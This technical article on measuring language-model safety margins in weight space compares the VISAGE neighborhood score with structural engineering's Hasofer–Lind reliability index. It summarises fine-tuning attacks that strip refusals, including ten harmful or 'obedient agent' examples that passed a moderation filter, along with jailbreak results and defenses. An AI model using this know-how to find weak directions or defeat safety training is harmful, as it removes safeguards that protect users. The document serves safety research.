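# Measuring safety margins in model weights with structural reliability theory

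## What is a safety margin in weight space?

A safety margin in weight space is the amount by which a language model's parameters can change before the model stops refusing harmful requests. This margin matters because people change those parameters all the time. A company that trains a finished model a little further on its own documents may unintentionally weaken the original developer's safety training, and someone who wants an unsafe model can do the same on purpose. Structural engineers have long worked on a similar problem, which is to estimate how far a beam is from failing without knowing exactly what load it will bear. Their approach, structural reliability theory, is one way to measure a model's safety margin. Machine-learning researchers have proposed another, which averages the safety of many slightly altered copies of the model.

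### Weights, refusals and fine-tuning

A language model is a function that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word is. Its output depends on its weights (also called parameters), the numbers that training adjusts. Each point in weight space is one complete setting of these numbers. A model with seven billion weights is a point in a space of seven billion dimensions, and training moves that point.

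Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of text. For safety training, they then train it on examples of good replies, including refusals of dangerous requests, or collect human judgments of its replies and adjust the weights to make the preferred kinds of reply more likely. Both methods change the same weights that hold the model's grammar, facts and coding skill, so later training for any purpose can disturb the refusals too.

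To check whether safety training worked, researchers send the model a list of harmful requests and measure the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of requests that the model fails to refuse. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) searches the replies for stock refusal phrases, which is fast. Other groups have a second language model judge whether each reply is harmful, which catches evasive or useless answers but adds the judge's own errors.

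Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a smaller dataset. It changes the starting weights θ₀ by an update δ, so the fine-tuned model has weights θ₀ + δ. Training looks for an update that makes the replies in the dataset as probable as possible, and unless the dataset contains refusals, nothing in that objective preserves the model's refusals. Many people now use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a variant that takes less compute. It freezes the original weights and trains small add-on matrices, which typically have less than 1% as many parameters as the full model, according to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026). These matrices still produce an update δ, but it is confined to a small part of weight space.

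### Ten examples against a safety-trained model

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made the problem widely known with an experiment in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two safety-trained models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, and tested them on 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. GPT-4 graded each reply from 1 to 5. Their "harmfulness rate" is the share of replies graded 5, which is somewhat stricter than ASR because a half-hearted answer to a harmful request may not get a 5.

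| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples, 5 passes | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples, 5 passes | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "obedient agent" examples, 10 passes | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (benign), 1 pass | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (benign), 1 pass | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ between rows because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instruction placed before the user's request. Later papers sometimes misreport these numbers. For example, *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) attributes the rise from 5.5% to 31.8% to Llama-2 instead of GPT-3.5.

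The fine-tuning in the first row cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service. The ten conversations in the third row contained no toxic text. They taught the model that it was an absolutely obedient agent, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of them. Alpaca and Dolly are a harder case for data screening, because they are ordinary collections of instructions and helpful answers, with nothing to screen out.

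This is also true of newer models. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine attacks on 21 models of up to eight billion parameters, including five versions of one Llama model with added defenses against tampering. They scored replies with StrongREJECT, a grader that runs from 0 (harmless) to 1 (compliant, specific and convincing), and counted only attacks that lowered a model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test by at most a tenth. Every model had a worst-case StrongREJECT score above 0.74, and the undefended models of seven to eight billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Size did not help much either, since a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.93 after fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples.

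The evidence on benign data is more mixed. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) repeated the Dolly experiment on newer models and again found a substantial rise in harmfulness, to StrongREJECT scores between 0.20 and 0.30. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on benign datasets and found that harmfulness generally rose in the first pass or two through the data, then fell back. Their two 8-billion-parameter models ended about where they had started, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, which was rather unsafe to begin with, often ended safer. Part of the disagreement probably comes from how each group chose its training settings. Hossain and colleagues searched for the settings that did the most damage, even with benign data, so their results estimate a worst case. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used settings that practitioners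 might choose for accuracy on the task, which is closer to ordinary use.

OpenAI is closing the self-serve fine-tuning service that Qi's group used. It restricted access on May 7, 2026, and existing active customers can start new jobs only until January 6, 2027, according to a notice that a developer quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Models with downloadable weights can still be fine-tuned in any way, and most of the recent measurements are of these models.

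### Why a low ASR is weak evidence of tolerance

The safest model before fine-tuning is not necessarily the one that withstands the most fine-tuning. The ASR of an unmodified model describes one point in weight space, but fine-tuning tolerance depends on what surrounds that point. Similarly, an engineer who knows only that a beam holds up its own weight can't tell whether it would crack under one more ton or fifty.

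ASRs close to zero also give little statistical basis for ranking models. Peng and colleagues tested four unmodified models on 520 harmful requests and got ASRs of 0.19%, 0.38%, 1.15% and 2.5%, or about one, two, six and thirteen failures. They then fine-tuned the models at the two ends of that range, LLaMA2 and Vicuna, on ten harmful examples. LLaMA2's ASR rose from 0.19% to 85.2%, and Vicuna's rose from 2.5% to 89.2%. LLaMA2 kept a small lead, but no one could have predicted the size of its rise from its starting ASR.

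*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese medical benchmark, compared two general-purpose Qwen3 models with medically fine-tuned versions and found that the safer model lost more. The 32-billion-parameter model's safety score fell from 6.40 to 4.85, and the 8-billion-parameter model's fell from 5.60 to 4.50. The larger model still scored higher, so its starting score was of some use as a guide, but it lost more than half of its lead. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a rule, but they do show that a model's starting score and its loss under fine-tuning are separate quantities. Hossain and colleagues complain that evaluators often measure only the starting score.

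### Load, resistance and the margin between them

Engineers distinguish a beam's resistance R, the largest load it can carry, from the load Q that it bears at a given time. The beam fails when the gap between them, R − Q, falls to zero. Neither quantity is known exactly, because concrete varies from batch to batch and traffic and wind vary by the hour, so engineers treat both as random and estimate the probability that Q will exceed R. That probability depends on how much R and Q vary as well as on the size of the gap. For example, a gap of 50 kilonewtons is much safer when the load typically varies by 5 kilonewtons than when it varies by 40.

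For a language model, the load is the update δ. Resistance is the model's capacity to absorb an update and keep refusing, and failure occurs when the ASR rises to a limit the developer set in advance. The load is random here too, because chance affects the order of the training examples and other details of a run, and because the original developer does not know what data future users will bring. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) argue that a robust safety estimate needs several rounds of fine-tuning and tests across the settings available to the user. In engineering terms, this means sampling the load many times instead of once.

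The comparison with a simple beam is imperfect because the load on a beam is a single number, in the same units as the resistance, while a model update has billions of components and its direction matters as much as its size. Chen and colleagues moved models equal distances in weight space in different directions. Moving in random directions left test scores unchanged up to a certain distance, but moving in a direction optimized to do damage ruined the model at the smallest distance they tried. So a model has a separate resistance for every direction. An attacker can also search for the weak directions, whereas loads such as wind are not chosen to cause damage.

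Let the safety score S(θ) be 100 minus the ASR of the model with weights θ, so that higher is safer, and let τ be the developer's chosen failure threshold. A fine-tuned model is safe if S(θ₀ + δ) is greater than τ, and it has failed otherwise. Whether a model has failed can depend on τ. If we use the harmfulness rates from 2023 in place of ASR, Llama-2 scores 83.9 and GPT-3.5 scores 68.2 after one pass through Alpaca. Only GPT-3.5 has failed if τ is 80, but both have failed if τ is 90.

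A reported safety margin also depends on the test requests and the judge used to measure it, much as a beam's rated strength depends on the kind of loading. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics problems and found it safer than the original on one list of harmful requests and less safe on another. Some of their other models, trained on multiple-choice questions, answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the automated judge marked many of these replies unsafe.

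There are two candidate measures of the margin. The neighborhood-averaged safety score is the mean of S over models sampled around θ₀. VISAGE, the metric Peng and colleagues proposed, is a version of this score. The Hasofer–Lind index, from structural engineering, is the distance from θ₀ to the nearest failing weight setting, measured in standard deviations of the updates the model is expected to undergo. No published study appears to have computed this index for a language model's weights, so its behavior there has to be derived.

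### Three meanings of "how much fine-tuning"

Fine-tuning tolerance is the amount of fine-tuning a model can undergo before S falls to τ. This amount can be measured by the number of training steps, the amount of data, or the distance the weights move, and a model that looks robust by one measure can look fragile by another.

A step is one adjustment of the weights, made after the training program processes a small batch of examples. The ten-example attack on Llama-2 took five steps. Published step counts may be unreliable. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers on defenses often claim to resist thousands or tens of thousands of hostile steps, while outside testers put the figure for the best defenses at several hundred. Steps also differ in length, since the user chooses a learning rate that scales each one. Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller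 batches generally worsened the damage from training on Alpaca.

The content of the examples matters more than their number, although counting them seems more natural to someone preparing a dataset. Ten harmful examples did more damage to both 2023 models than a full pass through the far larger Alpaca set. Llama-2 went from 50.0% after ten harmful examples to 80.3% after fifty, then stayed about level at 80.0% after a hundred. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which about 100 benign examples also severely degraded safety.

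Distance is the length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights. It can be a very misleading measure of tolerance. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on harmful examples while holding it close to its starting weights, θ₀. Between steps 60 and 600, the share of harmful replies rose from 8% to 73%, while the distance from θ₀ went from 0.90 to 0.88. Ordinary training on harmless tasks moved the weights by more than 2. For most reasonable thresholds, the model's tolerance was between 60 and 600 steps, but it had no definite tolerance in distance because a fairly safe model and a very unsafe one were almost equally far from θ₀. This happened because the training restricted distance, so steps and distance should track each other better in unrestricted fine-tuning.

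Both candidate measures are defined by regions and distances in weight space, but developers plan in training steps and examples. To convert between them, a developer would need to know how far and in which direction a given dataset and learning rate move the weights.

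## What does a neighborhood-averaged safety score measure?

VISAGE, the neighborhood-averaged safety score that Peng and colleagues proposed, samples altered models along random lines through weight space. Its name is short for "volumetric index for safety alignment guided by explanation", but it does not measure a volume, and its published formula leaves some doubt about whether it even measures the width of the safe region.

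### How VISAGE works

To score a model, Peng and colleagues go through these steps:

1. Draw a random direction d, with one number from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution for each weight.
2. Rescale d separately in each layer of the network, so that its part in that layer is as long as the layer's own weights.
3. Add α times the rescaled direction to the model's weights, moving α from −0.5 to 0.5 in 20 steps.
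4. At each step, send the altered model 80 harmful requests and record its ASR.
5. Subtract each ASR from 100 and average the results. Then repeat with two more random directions and average all three.

The requests are the first 80 of the 520 in AdvBench, a list often used in safety tests. The altered models always output the most probable next word, so only the directions are random. Scoring one model takes about 4,800 replies (3 directions × 20 steps × 80 requests) and no fine-tuning.

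The rescaling in step 2 makes different models comparable. Some networks give exactly the same outputs if one layer's weights become ten times larger and the next layer's ten times smaller, but a change of fixed size would disturb the shrunken layer far more than the enlarged one. If dᵢ is the part of the direction in layer i and θᵢ is that layer's weights, the rescaled part is

d̂ᵢ = ‖θᵢ‖ · dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖

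where the double bars stand for length. The whole rescaled direction d̂ is then as long as the model's whole list of weights, so α = 0.5 means a move of half that length. Peng and colleagues stopped there because they found the models completely broken beyond it.

The formula for one direction is

VISAGE = E[100 − ASR(θ₀ + αd̂)], with α uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, subject to ASR < 100

where E stands for the average over α. The quantity in brackets is the safety score S. Apart from the condition at the end, then, VISAGE is the average of S along a random line.

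Peng and colleagues used three directions because, when they tried eight on LLaMA2-7B-chat, the average of three was already close to the final value. They also computed a two-dimensional version, which adds two random directions at once, each with its own coefficient. It ranked their four models in the same order, so they then used the one-dimensional version, which takes less computation.

### The safety basin

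VISAGE summarizes the shape of the curve that Peng and colleagues saw when they plotted ASR against α. For LLaMA2, LLaMA3, Mistral and Vicuna, ASR stayed near its starting level while the changes were small, then rose almost in a single step. They called the flat region a safety basin. They found a similar shape when they replaced the keyword search with Llama Guard 2, a language model that classifies replies as safe or unsafe, and when they switched to a second list of harmful requests. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA2 chat model had a wider basin than the 7-billion-parameter one.

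The result surprised them, since fine-tuning on ten harmful examples is enough to undo a model's refusals. A model can be this fragile without becoming less safe under every change to its weights, because fine-tuning does not move the weights in a random direction. In a space of seven billion dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 0.00001, so a random line is almost exactly perpendicular to the path that fine-tuning takes. When Peng and colleagues plotted fine-tuning runs, they used the line from the starting weights to the final weights, because a random line would miss nearly all of the movement. VISAGE therefore describes typical directions, and whether it also predicts the effects of fine-tuning has to be tested empirically.

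Later papers define the basin with a threshold. *AsFT* (2025), which proposes a safer fine-tuning method, takes a flat slice through weight space along two random directions. The basin is the set of points in the slice, within set limits, where ASR is no higher than the threshold. *AsFT* also uses an "effective perturbation length", the furthest a model can move in a given direction and stay safe. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) define the basin in the full weight space as the set of points that meet the threshold and are connected to the starting weights. A fine-tuned model can be inside this basin even if the straight line back to the start crosses an unsafe region, as long as another route is safe.

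Researchers disagree about whether basins are unique to safety. Peng and colleagues tested altered copies of LLaMA2 on three subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The scores changed gradually, and on abstract algebra the model did at least as well at α = 0.2 as with its original weights. They concluded that the basin shape is unique to safety. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, found a basin of basic capabilities that comes from pre-training, with smaller basins for math, coding and safety inside it. The MMLU test may have been too weak to reveal a sharp drop, because the scores had little room to fall. The scores plotted in Peng and colleagues' talk slides range from about 20% to 60%, and guessing on four-option questions gets 25% on average.

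ASR outside the basin can also overstate how dangerous the model is, because a keyword search finds no refusal in gibberish and counts it as a successful attack. Peng and colleagues printed some of LLaMA2's replies along one random line. At α = −0.25, the model solved an arithmetic problem correctly and also began a guide to creating computer viruses, which is a real safety failure. At α = −0.5 and 0.5, it answered both requests with unrelated words. The miscounting is probably limited to points where α is beyond 0.4 in either direction, a fifth of the sample, because the model's text remained fluent elsewhere.

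### What a score of 85 means

Suppose a basin is a perfect step, so the model refuses every harmful request while α is within w of zero and none beyond that. If failed points count as zero, the score is the percentage of the range that lies inside the basin. The range has length 1 and the basin has length 2w, so the score is 200w for any w up to 0.5. LLaMA2-7B-chat scored 85.32, which would make w about 0.43. A random change would then have to exceed about 43% of the length of the model's weights before the refusals disappeared.

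The condition "ASR < 100" can also mean that points with an ASR of 100 drop out of the average. Only the points inside the basin then remain, and each contributes 100, so every step-shaped basin scores 100, whether w is 0.05 or 0.45. The score would reflect how deep the basin is and how steeply its walls rise, but would not directly measure its width.

Peng and colleagues do not explain which calculation they used, but several clues suggest they dropped the failed points. They call VISAGE "an average depth within the safety basin" and propose basin width as a separate metric for future work, which would be odd if the score were already proportional to width. The virus guide at α = −0.25 is also hard to reconcile with a half-width of 0.43, although it is only one reply on one line.

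The two-dimensional scores are another clue. The paper's opening figure gives two scores for each model, 64.45 and 77.37 for Vicuna, 68.87 and 82.04 for Mistral, 73.26 and 85.32 for LLaMA2, and 77.83 and 90.40 for LLaMA3. The higher scores match the one-dimensional scores elsewhere in the paper, so the lower ones are presumably two-dimensional. In two dimensions, the sampled models fill a square with sides of length 1. If LLaMA2's basin were a step with a half-width of 0.43 in every direction, it would be a disk covering about 57% of that square, and the two-dimensional score would be 57 with failed points counted as zero, but the reported score is 73.26. A clean step with failed points counted as zero therefore can't produce both LLaMA2 scores unless the basin is far from circular in that plane. Sloping walls could produce both scores whether or not failed points were counted, so this is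 more evidence against the figure of 0.43 than proof that failed points were left out.

The paper gives Vicuna-7B-v1.5 a VISAGE score of 73.26 in the table of fine-tuning results and 77.37 in the table of system prompts. The 73.26 appears to be LLaMA2's two-dimensional score and was most likely copied into the wrong row, so 77.37 is probably the number to use.

The treatment of failed points can greatly change a score. Suppose 10 of the 20 sampled points are perfectly safe and the other 10 have an ASR of 100. Dropping the failures gives a score of 100. If each failed model instead refuses one of its 80 requests, its ASR is 98.75, so it stays in the average and the score falls to 50.6, even though the models are slightly safer. Peng and colleagues' released code computes VISAGE and saves every model reply, so rerunning it could show which calculation produced the published scores.

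VISAGE is an average over the whole neighborhood only if failures are counted as zero. Even then, the score combines the width of the safety basin with its depth. A model that refuses everything up to w = 0.3 and nothing beyond scores 60, as does a model with a lopsided basin that ends at 0.1 on one side and 0.5 on the other, and a model that refuses 60% of requests everywhere. With a failure threshold τ of 80, the last model has already failed before any fine-tuning.

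### Different scores for the same weights

VISAGE also depends on the system prompt, the text placed in front of each request. Peng and colleagues tested six models with several system prompts. These included a role-play prompt, which used the "obedient agent" persona from Qi and colleagues' experiment, and LLaMA2's standard prompt, which asks for helpful, honest and safe answers.

| Model | No prompt | Own default prompt | LLaMA2's prompt | Role-play prompt |
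|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 80.68 | 85.32 | 85.32 | 86.56 |
| LLaMA3-8B-instruct | 81.10 | none | 90.40 | 78.40 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 | 20.78 | 74.11 | 85.66 | 52.65 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 | 64.90 | 82.04 | 73.69 | 75.54 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.3 | 56.13 | 82.03 | 80.18 | 77.13 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 73.56 | 77.37 | 81.62 | 81.61 |

Removing the system prompt lowered the safety score of Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 by more than 53 points, even though its weights did not change. This drop is about four times the gap between the best and worst of the four models in the main ranking. The prompt can also change the order of the models. With their default prompts, Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 beats Vicuna-7B-v1.5 by almost five points, but with no prompt Vicuna leads by almost nine. LLaMA3's first place depends on a prompt taken from LLaMA2, and without any prompt the two are nearly tied.

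In Peng and colleagues' results, LLaMA2's prompt lowered the safety score of Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 by about eight points and that of Vicuna-7B-v1.3 by about two. These results don't support their conclusion that the prompt improves safety in every model.

A VISAGE score therefore depends on both the weights and the prompt. For models with downloadable weights, the scores without a prompt are probably more relevant, because whoever runs the model can delete the prompt.

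The choice of harmful requests also affects the score, and can even make a model's neighbors look safer than the model itself. Peng and colleagues tried six jailbreaks, prompts that earlier researchers had written to get around LLaMA2's refusals. Four worked on the original model, for an ASR of 67%. Some slightly altered copies of the model had a much lower ASR, probably because the search for a jailbreak fits the prompt closely to one setting of the weights. Averaging over a neighborhood would hide this weakness of the original model.

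### Lines, balls and Gaussian noise

The average safety of nearby models depends on how those models are sampled. VISAGE samples α uniformly, so half of the sampled models lie within the inner half of the range. In a space with billions of dimensions, other standard ways of sampling give very different results.

One way to average safety over a neighborhood is to sample points uniformly from a ball of radius R around the starting weights. The volume of an n-dimensional ball is proportional to the nth power of its radius, so the share of the ball within distance r of the center is (r/R)ⁿ. When n is seven billion, practically all of the volume is very close to the surface. Even a safe basin with a radius of 99.99999% of R would contain only about e⁻⁷⁰⁰ of the volume. The average safety over the ball would therefore be practically zero, although the weights could move almost all the way to the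 surface in any direction without the model failing.

Gaussian noise has a similar effect. Adding independent noise with standard deviation σ to each of n weights moves the model a total distance very close to σ√n. For seven billion weights and σ = 0.01, that distance is about 837 and typically varies by less than 0.001% between samples. A Gaussian average therefore measures safety at a single distance from the original weights. For a step-shaped basin with the same radius in every direction, the average is 100 if σ√n is less than the radius and 0 if it is greater.

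Uniform sampling along a line avoids this sudden switch, and the score can rise gradually with the width of the basin. But it gives equal weight to a change of 1% and a change of 49%, whatever sizes of change fine-tuning produces. VISAGE also rescales the change layer by layer, so its length in each layer depends on how large the layer's weights are, whereas with a single σ for the whole network it depends on how many weights the layer has.

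Chen and colleagues define a basin using Gaussian noise. Informally, a model has a σ-basin if noise of standard deviation σ leaves its performance almost unchanged, so the largest σ it can withstand measures the basin's size. They also drew random lines whose lengths matched the expected length of the noise. For Qwen2.5-7B at σ = 0.01, they concluded with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions form a basin in a strict sense.

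A claim like this requires testing more than the three directions VISAGE uses. To be 99% confident that over 90% of directions pass a test, a researcher needs at least 44 random directions that all pass, because 0.9 to the 44th power is just under 0.01. At the same confidence level, three passes out of three show only that more than about 22% of directions would pass. The average over three directions may be quite stable, as Peng and colleagues found, but a stable average is weak evidence about the unusual directions that an attacker would look for.

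### Why basin volume is a poor margin

Bach and colleagues describe VISAGE as a measure of basin volume, and higher scores as a sign of larger basins. Volume would behave quite differently. Let r(u) be the distance from the starting weights to the edge of the basin in direction u, and suppose that each line from the center leaves the basin only once. The basin's volume is then

V = Vₙ · E[r(u)ⁿ]

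where Vₙ is the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1 and the average runs over all directions. In principle, a researcher could estimate the volume by measuring r(u) along a sample of random directions.

The exponent makes such an estimate nearly useless as a safety margin. Suppose the basin's radius is 0.43 in one direction and 0.44 in another. With n = seven billion dimensions, the longer radius contributes (0.44/0.43)ⁿ times as much to the average, a number with about 70 million digits. The average therefore depends almost entirely on the longest radius in the sample, which is in the direction where the model is most robust. Taking the nth root gives a number of ordinary size, but it is still close to the longest radius.

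If failed points count as zero, VISAGE for a step-shaped basin is 200 times the average radius, provided the edges lie within the sampled range. Short and long radii then have equal weight, which is more sensible for a margin, but a long radius in one direction can still offset a short one in another. The effective perturbation length in *AsFT* keeps the radii separate, so a researcher can report the smallest as well as the average. However, a random sample of directions will rarely include those in which the model is weakest.

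### Ranking defenses with VISAGE

Some researchers now use VISAGE to compare ways of protecting a model during fine-tuning. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on Dolly, the benign instruction set that Qi and colleagues had used, and compared ordinary LoRA with three defenses. Before fine-tuning, Vaccine trains a model to tolerate disturbances to its internal signals. SaLoRA adds a fixed module that keeps new features separate from those involved in safety. The third, their own method, adjusts the weights after fine-tuning to make harmful replies less likely while preserving performance on the task.

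| Method | Harmful replies | VISAGE |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, no defense | 24.7% | 21.1 |
| Vaccine | 19.3% | 28.8 |
| SaLoRA | 3.4% | 32.1 |
| Curvature-aware restoration | 1.5% | 56.1 |

The methods rank in the same order in both columns, but the gaps between them are very different. SaLoRA comes within two percentage points of the curvature-aware method on harmful replies but is 24 points behind it on VISAGE. Vaccine allows more than five times as many harmful replies as SaLoRA but has almost the same VISAGE score. So the neighborhood average contains information that the fine-tuned model's own ASR lacks. Whether that information is useful depends on what happens to these models in a second round of fine-tuning, which the VISAGE comparison did not include.

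Bach and colleagues (2026) used VISAGE to study which training examples do the most damage. They sorted the Dolly examples by gradient size, which measures how strongly each example would change the weights, and fine-tuned two models on 3,000 examples at a time.

| Training examples | Qwen-2.5-7B: VISAGE | Qwen-2.5-7B: ASR | LLaMA-3.1-8B: VISAGE | LLaMA-3.1-8B: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.5 | 2.1% | 67.7 | 3.2% |
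| Middling gradients | 65.5 | 5.8% | 59.3 | 4.9% |
| Random choice | 57.0 | 12.7% | 52.8 | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 48.8 | 18.4% | 48.9 | 15.1% |

VISAGE and ASR again agree on the order. The group measures "alignment drift" as the fall in VISAGE from the original model, so it uses the score as an outcome of fine-tuning rather than a forecast. They would have liked to limit this drift during training, but computing VISAGE repeatedly takes too many model replies, and the score has no gradient to train on. They instead select examples by gradient size because it is much easier to compute.

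They also averaged over 100 directions, which is clearly better than three, but calibrated the range of α separately for each model. For a step-shaped basin inside the range, with failed points at zero, the score is 100w/a, where a is the largest α. A basin with w = 0.2 scores 40 if the range ends at 0.5 and 80 if it ends at 0.25. Qwen's score of 78.5 and LLaMA's 67.7 are therefore not evidence that Qwen has the wider basin. Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. After fine-tuning on Dolly without a defense, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 21.1 in the 2025 paper and 57.0 in the 2026 paper, where the training examples were randomly selected. The two experiments used different training settings and set the range differently, so the 36-point gap can't be attributed to either one.

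## How do structural engineers measure distance to failure?

Structural engineers measure distance to failure in standard deviations. Older design rules instead used a factor of safety, which is the capacity of a structure divided by the demand on it. Engineers at first set this factor purely by judgment, without explicitly accounting for how much capacity and demand vary, according to Der Kiureghian's *Structural and System Reliability*.

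Suppose a beam's resistance R has a mean of 60 kilonewtons and a standard deviation of 9, and its load Q has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 6. Its factor of safety is 60/20 = 3. If R and Q are independent and normally distributed, the beam has about a 1 in 9,200 chance of failing. Doubling both standard deviations leaves the factor of safety at 3 but raises the chance of failure to about 1 in 31.

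### The failure probability

Engineers describe failure with a limit-state function g, which is positive where the structure is safe and zero or negative where it has failed. For the beam, g = R − Q, and the failure boundary is the line R = Q. A real structure may have dozens of random inputs, and computing g once may take a long simulation. If x stands for all the inputs and f(x) for their joint probability density, the failure probability is

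P_F = ∫ f(x) dx, over all x with g(x) ≤ 0

This integral adds up the probability of every combination of inputs that breaks the structure. It is usually hard to compute because the failure region is defined only implicitly (Sudret, 2012, *Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification*). An engineer can check whether a given combination fails, but has no formula for the whole region.

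Monte Carlo simulation avoids this problem by drawing random inputs and counting the failures. The method is simple and unbiased, but it needs many runs when failures are rare. Sudret's rule is that estimating a probability of 10⁻ʳ with a standard error of 10% takes about 10ʳ⁺² runs. The beam would need about 920,000 runs, which is trivial when each run is a subtraction but far too many when each is a detailed simulation. *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (Robjanghvad and Youwai, 2026) cites an earlier study of a soil slope that took 60,000 analyses and about 500 hours. Engineers therefore looked for a measure of safety that needs only a few evaluations of g.

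### Cornell's index and its flaw

C. Allin Cornell, whose 1969 paper laid the foundation for probability-based design codes, divided the mean of the margin by its standard deviation:

β_C = mean of g / standard deviation of g = (60 − 20) / √(9² + 6²) = 40 / 10.82 = 3.70

The average beam is 3.70 standard deviations from failure. If the margin is normally distributed, the failure probability is Φ(−3.70), or 1 in 9,200, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The index itself requires only means, standard deviations and any correlations, with no assumption about the shape of the distributions.

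Few real limit-state functions are as simple as R − Q. For the others, engineers replaced g with its tangent at the mean values of the inputs and calculated the index from that. The result depended on how they wrote g, even when the different forms described the same failure. For example, a beam fails when R − Q reaches zero, which is also when the logarithm of R/Q reaches zero. Ditlevsen and Madsen (2005), in *Structural Reliability Methods*, give another form, the cube of R − Q, which always has the same sign as R − Q.

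| Limit-state function | Cornell's index | Implied failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| R − Q | 3.70 | 1 in 9,200 |
| ln(R/Q) | 3.28 | 1 in 1,900 |
| (R − Q)³ | 1.23 | 1 in 9 |

The logarithmic version is ln(60/20) divided by √(0.15² + 0.30²), where 0.15 and 0.30 are the standard deviations of R and Q as fractions of their means. Writers of early structural codes used both of the first two versions. Ditlevsen and Madsen say the inconsistency did little harm at the time, because engineers mostly compared similar structures using the same formula. It became a problem once they wanted to compare different kinds of structures.

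Alfredo Ang and Cornell published the fullest statement of the method in 1974 and acknowledged its flaw in a discussion at the end. Der Kiureghian notes that Abraham Hasofer and Niels Lind had resolved the flaw in a paper four months earlier, and their solution replaced the method.

### The Hasofer–Lind index

*Exact and Invariant Second-Moment Code Format* (Hasofer and Lind, 1974) describes its method as "fully invariant under any change of formulation of the failure criteria". The method measures the distance to the failure boundary, so the values of g elsewhere don't matter. All three functions in the table are zero on the line R = Q and therefore get the same index.

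The first step is to rescale the variables so that each has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one:

u₁ = (R − 60) / 9 and u₂ = (Q − 20) / 6

The origin now stands for an average beam under an average load. The failure boundary R = Q becomes the line 40 + 9u₁ − 6u₂ = 0, and the Hasofer–Lind index is the shortest distance from the origin to that line:

β_HL = min ‖u‖ over all u with G(u) = 0

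where G is the limit-state function written in the rescaled variables. For the beam, the nearest point is u = (−3.08, 2.05), at a distance of 3.70. This is the design point. In the original units, it is a beam whose resistance has fallen to 32.3 kilonewtons under a load that has risen to 32.3.

The design point is also the most probable point on the boundary if the rescaled variables are independent standard normals, because their joint density depends only on distance from the origin and falls as that distance grows. The direction from the origin to the design point shows what is most likely to cause a failure. The squared coordinates of the beam's design point add up to 3.70², and u₁² is 69% of that total, so uncertainty about resistance matters more than uncertainty about load.

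If the variables are correlated, the rescaling must also remove the correlations. An equivalent formula in the original units is

β_HL² = min (x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ) over all x with g(x) = 0

where μ holds the means and C is the covariance matrix, which records how much each variable varies and how they vary together. The inverse matrix makes a given change count for less in a direction where large changes are common. The index therefore depends on the load model as well as on the structure. If the standard deviation of the load rose from 6 to 12, the beam would still fail at exactly the same combinations of R and Q, but its index would drop from 3.70 to 2.67.

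Hasofer and Lind's original index uses only means, standard deviations and correlations. Engineers who know the full distributions now usually transform each variable so that it is exactly standard normal, then measure the distance the same way.

### Searching for the design point

For a straight boundary, a formula gives the design point directly. For a curved one, engineers often use the Hasofer–Lind–Rackwitz–Fiessler algorithm, which also carries the names of two researchers who extended the method in 1978. It works as follows:

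1. Start at a point u₀, usually the origin.
2. At the current point uₖ, compute G(uₖ) and the gradient ∇G(uₖ), which lists the slope of G along each variable.
3. Replace G with the linear function that has the same value and slopes at uₖ.
4. Move to the point nearest the origin where this linear function is zero:

   uₖ₊₁ = [∇G(uₖ) · uₖ − G(uₖ)] ∇G(uₖ) / ‖∇G(uₖ)‖²

5. Repeat from step 2 until the point stops moving and G is practically zero. Its distance from the origin is the index.

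The search reaches the design point in one step with g = R − Q, because this function is linear, and in four steps with g = ln(R/Q).

| Step | Resistance | Load | Distance from origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.0 | 20.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 46.8 | 37.6 | 3.28 |
| 2 | 33.1 | 34.9 | 3.88 |
| 3 | 32.0 | 31.8 | 3.69 |
| 4 | 32.3 | 32.3 | 3.70 |

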